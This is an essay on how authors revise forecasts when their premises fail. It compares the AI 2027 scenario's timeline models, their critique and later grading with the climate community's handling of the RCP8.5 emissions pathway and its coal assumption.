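An author whose premise has failed can correct one passage, rewrite the story from that point, add a branch or withdraw the scenario. Suppose a forecaster expected a new ferry to lead to a hotel on a small island. If the ferry starts in June instead of May, and nothing else depends on the month, she can correct the date. If the company cancels the ferry for good, she has to rewrite the story from the first sailing onwards. If the company postpones its decision for a year, she can keep the story and add a branch in which the ferry never comes. If islanders are about to put their savings into the hotel because of a story she no longer believes, she should withdraw it by telling people to stop using it as a forecast, though she can leave it online as a record.

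| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one passage | Little depends on the passage, and the reason for the change affects nothing else | The old premise survives elsewhere in the story |
| Rewrite from that point | The premise has clearly failed and much depends on it | The author starts rewriting too late in the story |
| Add a branch | Both versions are still likely enough to matter | Readers assume that both are equally likely |
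| Withdraw the scenario | No version close to the story is likely any more, or people rely on it for something it can't support | People also discard the parts that were sound |

### Changes to AI 2027 before publication

Some of the premises of *AI 2027* failed while it was still a draft. Kokotajlo recalls in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that an early version had California passing SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. The published story has no meaningful regulation of AI, which Kokotajlo calls "reading the tea leaves on the trends".

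The team seems to have removed the bill from the scenario and also lowered their expectations for other laws, taking its failure as evidence about what American politics would allow. That was reasonable if the same opposition would have defeated other bills. If the governor had objected only to this bill's wording, the veto would have been much weaker evidence about the next one.

The team avoided another premise by waiting. Their first draft seemed to need a forecast of the 2024 presidential election, but then they realised the election would be over before they published.

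*AI 2027* handled its date less well. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In February 2025, about two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median for human-level AI to 2028, mainly because his colleagues' modelling had persuaded him, but the story stayed in 2027. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that they kept the date because Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely single year and because "it would be annoying to change".

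Both reasons are understandable, but a short note at the top would have taken very little work. When the AI Futures Project published new estimates in January 2026, several newspapers compared the year previously given as most likely with the new medians, which made the change look bigger than it was. The project then added a paragraph to the scenario's foreword explaining that the authors had never been confident of 2027.

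### The model behind the date

The most detailed criticism of the date came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal went through the code that the group had used to forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive.

The simpler of the group's two models extrapolates an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the system completes 80% of the time. The horizon starts at 15 minutes in 2025. In one version of the model it doubles at a steady rate. In another, which each forecaster gave a probability of roughly 40%, every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second just over four, and so on. The time for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

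4.5 + (4.5 × 0.9) + (4.5 × 0.9²) + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

In this version, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years wherever it starts. When someone changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the premise that each doubling gets easier. Yet the original model fixed the rate at 10%, while it allowed for uncertainty in many less important numbers.

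Past data can't settle whether the premise is true, and the arguments on both sides are plausible guesses. titotal fitted two curves to the same measurements, and they matched almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months. The group mainly argued that a person who can do a one-month task needs few extra skills for a two-month task, whereas going from one day to two may require more. titotal replied that AI systems learn from examples, and that there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

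Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that a graph they had shared didn't represent the model's typical results, dropped one of their arguments for faster doublings and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But he defended the conclusion that a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was a serious possibility. The updated models gave it a roughly 25–40% chance. Someone who was very confident that doublings don't get easier by themselves, but accepted everything else, would still get a chance above 10%.

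Lifland also argued that a forecaster has to include important effects even if nobody can measure them yet. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* takes a similar view and calls the critique useful but too strict in places about matching past data. A forecaster can't avoid such guesses, but she can show readers how much the forecast depends on each one. A table giving the date with and without faster doublings would have been more informative than the graph.

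Lifland later moved his median for human-level AI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. In December 2025 the group replaced that model with the AI Futures Model, whose early results had already led Lifland to move his median to 2035. The table shows the authors' medians for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
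|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The dates in the last row moved earlier again. So did the dates for a nearer milestone, an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so both shortened their estimate of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

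Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thinks the milestone requires from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, they reach the lower threshold about six months sooner. His impression of one model may therefore account for a good part of his revision.

The group left the story unchanged throughout, which seems sensible given the table. If they had rewritten it in January 2026 around a date of 2030, they would have had reason to rewrite it again by April. Publishing the new dates separately also let readers compare the unchanged text with events.

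### Grading the story and slowing its clock

Kokotajlo's group has a method for using a scenario whose dates are wrong. They check whether events are roughly following the scenario, estimate how fast events are moving compared with it, and stretch or shrink the remaining dates to match. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) applied this method to the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

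In the story, AI progresses rapidly from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from December 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% depends on how the authors combined the 15 individual predictions. Seven concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so they averaged by category to keep it from dominating the result. A plain average gives 75%. The corrected graph also made it unclear which curve counted as the prediction. Growth in time horizons was running at 66% of the expected pace when measured against the curve the group had originally shown, but at 104% when measured against a typical curve from the model itself.

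By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had put the pace higher, at about 70–90%, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By the same arithmetic, the rise would begin between March and October 2027. Their accompanying forecasts assume developers go as fast as they technically can, so a deliberate pause wouldn't show that the forecasts were wrong.

A slower clock works well if everything slows down together. The results for 2025 suggest that it didn't.

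| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Revenue was higher than the scenario had predicted, while the test score and the valuation were lower. In a later reply on Second Thoughts, someone who appears to be one of the graders wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction.

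The amount by which AI speeds up AI research was also well behind the forecast, but mainly because the group had overestimated the initial speed-up. A trial by the research organisation METR later found that early-2025 tools had slowed experienced programmers down. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, the group's estimate for late 2025 was about what they had originally believed for early 2025. Because the false premise was about the starting point, slowing the whole timeline to correct for it would also delay later events that didn't depend on it.

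The leader's advantage is the clearest example of an error that a slower timeline can't correct. If everything in the scenario took proportionally longer, a lead of 3–9 months would become about 5–14 months. The real lead was shorter than the scenario's, so slowing the scenario down couldn't produce it. One reader of the grading doubted that it made sense to name a leader at all, since different companies were ahead in different areas.

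Government action also seems to have come early. In Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, the American government "wakes up" in early 2027 and starts bringing AI companies under its influence, perhaps after seeing what AI could do in cyberwarfare. The White House order on cyber models and the export controls on Anthropic's models both came in June 2026, about half a year earlier than in the story, while AI research progressed more slowly than the story predicted. Officials may therefore have more time to prepare before AI can automate research, and a company deciding whether to slow down could face a very different choice.

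An author can keep the slower pace for the technical milestones, since each depends strongly on the one before it. The shorter lead needs a separate branch, because it changes who can risk slowing down. In January 2026 the group published something close to this branch, a scenario by Steven Veld and colleagues in which OpenBrain's rivals are only a month behind. The early government action could justify another branch, but nobody in the group appears to have written it.

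### Moving an event to an earlier year

The AI Futures Project had to make a different kind of repair while drafting its next scenario, which was about what governments should do. The scenario had the United States and China pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder, but much of the technology for verifying the pause didn't exist yet. The group says it added a crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story.

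Changing only the pause wouldn't have helped, because the preparation for it has to start much earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the verification technology would take one to two years to prepare, so for a pause beginning in, say, January 2029, the programme should start by January 2027 to be safe. Someone has to fund that work before the crisis that makes the pause attractive. The authors concluded that verification research should be a higher priority today.

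The finished scenario also shows how to treat a premise that is nearly true. It estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. Rather than round this up to all of them, it estimates how long a country would need to build a dangerous AI in secret with the remaining 1.5%, which comes to more than ten years. The treaty therefore gives the countries a limited time to finish making AI safe. This is one reason the story reaches superintelligence around 2040 instead of putting it off for a century.

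Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation. They write that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the scenario's treaty. Kokotajlo had earlier planned to add the scenario to *AI 2027* as another branch, but it appeared on a separate website. It doesn't replace *AI 2027* as a prediction, and nothing else had by late November 2026, when the AI Futures Project had listed no later scenario.

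A recommendation fails differently from a forecast. If the United States and China never sign a treaty, the authors won't have predicted wrongly, but governments won't be able to follow the plan as written. One reader of Kokotajlo and colleagues said the treaty assumes that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence and that they will leave the AI companies in private hands. Politicians who saw AI that way, he argued, would have every reason to take over the companies. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

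### RCP8.5 and the coal premise

Kokotajlo's group can revise *AI 2027* quickly because it controls the text. Changing RCP8.5 was much harder for climate researchers because thousands of other studies had used it.

RCP8.5 is a pathway for greenhouse gases in the atmosphere up to 2100. Researchers developed it and three others for the climate models of the early 2010s, so that every team could simulate the same futures and compare results. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre, compared with pre-industrial times. In a typical model this leads to a little more than 4°C of warming.

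In the scenario that Riahi and colleagues described in 2011, the world's population grows to 12 billion, technology improves slowly, governments adopt no climate policy, and people burn much more coal. The scenario was near the top of the range that researchers had published for a world without climate policy. But many people who used it called it "business as usual", as if it were the most likely result of doing nothing new.

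The RCP8.5 climate scenario depended on a premise about coal. In *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?*, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) traced this premise to energy models that assumed companies would learn to extract ever more coal at a reasonable cost, so that it could replace oil and gas as those became scarce. They argued that this assumption had distorted energy forecasts since the 1970s. They called RCP8.5 exceptionally unlikely and said that researchers shouldn't give priority to an 8.5 pathway in future work.

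The objection reached a wider audience in January 2020, when Hausfather and Peters wrote in *Nature* that the "business as usual" story was misleading. Pathways like RCP8.5 generally required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which was more than some estimates of recoverable coal. Existing policies pointed to about 3°C of warming. They objected to presenting the worst case as the most likely one, not to studying it. They also thought coal use might have peaked in 2013. It has since set new records, but the rise is tiny compared with a fivefold increase.

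### Which climate studies depended on the coal

The US government's *Fourth National Climate Assessment* (2018) suggests that some results depend on the premise more than others. It compared yearly damage in the United States in 2090 under RCP8.5 and under RCP4.5, a pathway with much lower emissions.

| Type of damage in 2090 | Yearly cost under RCP8.5 | Reduction under RCP4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost working hours | $155 billion | 48% |
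| Deaths from extreme temperatures | $141 billion | 58% |
| Damage to coastal property | $118 billion | 22% |

If RCP8.5 is too high, the estimate for deaths should fall much more than the one for coastal property. Seas respond slowly to warming, so much of this century's rise would also happen under RCP4.5. RCP4.5 isn't necessarily the right replacement, but the comparison shows why cutting every figure by the same percentage wouldn't correct all these studies.

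Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the RCP8.5 pathway in August 2020 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, and they found that the total since 2005 was within 1% of the pathway's. They also argued that RCP8.5 was the best match for emissions up to 2050 under existing and announced policies. On this view, it remained useful for decisions over that period, such as a bank assessing a 30-year mortgage or a city planning a sea wall.

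Hausfather and Peters replied that the match relied on hard-to-measure emissions from land use, such as clearing forests. Fossil fuel emissions were on course to fall well below the pathway. If Hausfather and Peters were right, the total had matched partly for the wrong reason, and the match was poor evidence about later decades.

The disagreement matters less for the mortgage than for projections of the end of the century, because the pathways lead to fairly similar temperatures until about the 2040s and most of RCP8.5's extra coal comes later. If the coal premise fails, a study of 2035 may need little change, but a study of 2090 may need new calculations.

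### Why the replacement took so long

By the time Ritchie and Dowlatabadi published their criticism, climate researchers had already designed the next set of pathways. It included SSP5-8.5, which had the same heating in 2100 but a new story behind it. In the new story, the world is rich, technology advances quickly, and the population falls to about seven billion by 2100, but people use a lot of energy and get it from fossil fuels. Like the old story, it required a huge amount of coal.

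Researchers had good reasons to keep the number. They could compare new climate models with old ones only if both simulated similar futures. Strong heating also makes the effects of greenhouse gases easier to distinguish from natural variations in the weather. Neither use requires the pathway to be likely. But someone who used the same simulations to estimate the cost of climate change in 2090 did need a likely pathway, or at least a clear statement that this one wasn't likely.

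In its 2021 report on climate science, the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, acknowledged the debate about high-emission pathways but continued to use SSP5-8.5. It noted that greenhouse gas concentrations could still reach the levels in that scenario, because warming could cause forests, soils and oceans to absorb less carbon than expected or release more. Those concentrations are therefore possible without the coal use the scenario assumed, but this doesn't restore the original estimate of how likely they are.

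The plans for CMIP7, the latest round of climate modelling, drop the very high emissions of SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who set out the new scenarios in 2025 and 2026, judge emissions that high implausible because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. Their highest scenario, called High, has lower emissions than SSP5-8.5 and describes a world that abandons some of its existing climate policies and continues to rely on fossil fuels. The other scenarios range down to very low emissions, and some change course partway through the century.

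This is close to a withdrawal, about nine years after Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's criticism. Modelling teams need years to agree on new scenarios and run them on supercomputers, and researchers who study floods, harvests and deaths have to wait for the results. The modellers who create a pathway also can't withdraw other people's papers that use it. The *AI 2027* website shows corrections to every visitor, but someone who finds a 2016 study of wheat harvests may never learn that researchers no longer favour its emissions pathway.

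Authors who build on a climate scenario can make such corrections easier by reporting results for each degree of warming as well as for each year, as the IPCC's 2021 report did for many effects. If a study gives the effect on wheat at 2°C, 3°C and 4°C, a reader can replace the pathway and keep the findings, though effects that build up slowly, such as rising seas, also depend on how long the warming lasts. A study that gives only the 2090 harvest under RCP8.5 is much harder to correct, because somebody has to find the original model and run it again. Someone building on *AI 2027* could similarly describe what follows the superhuman coder without tying it to March 2027.
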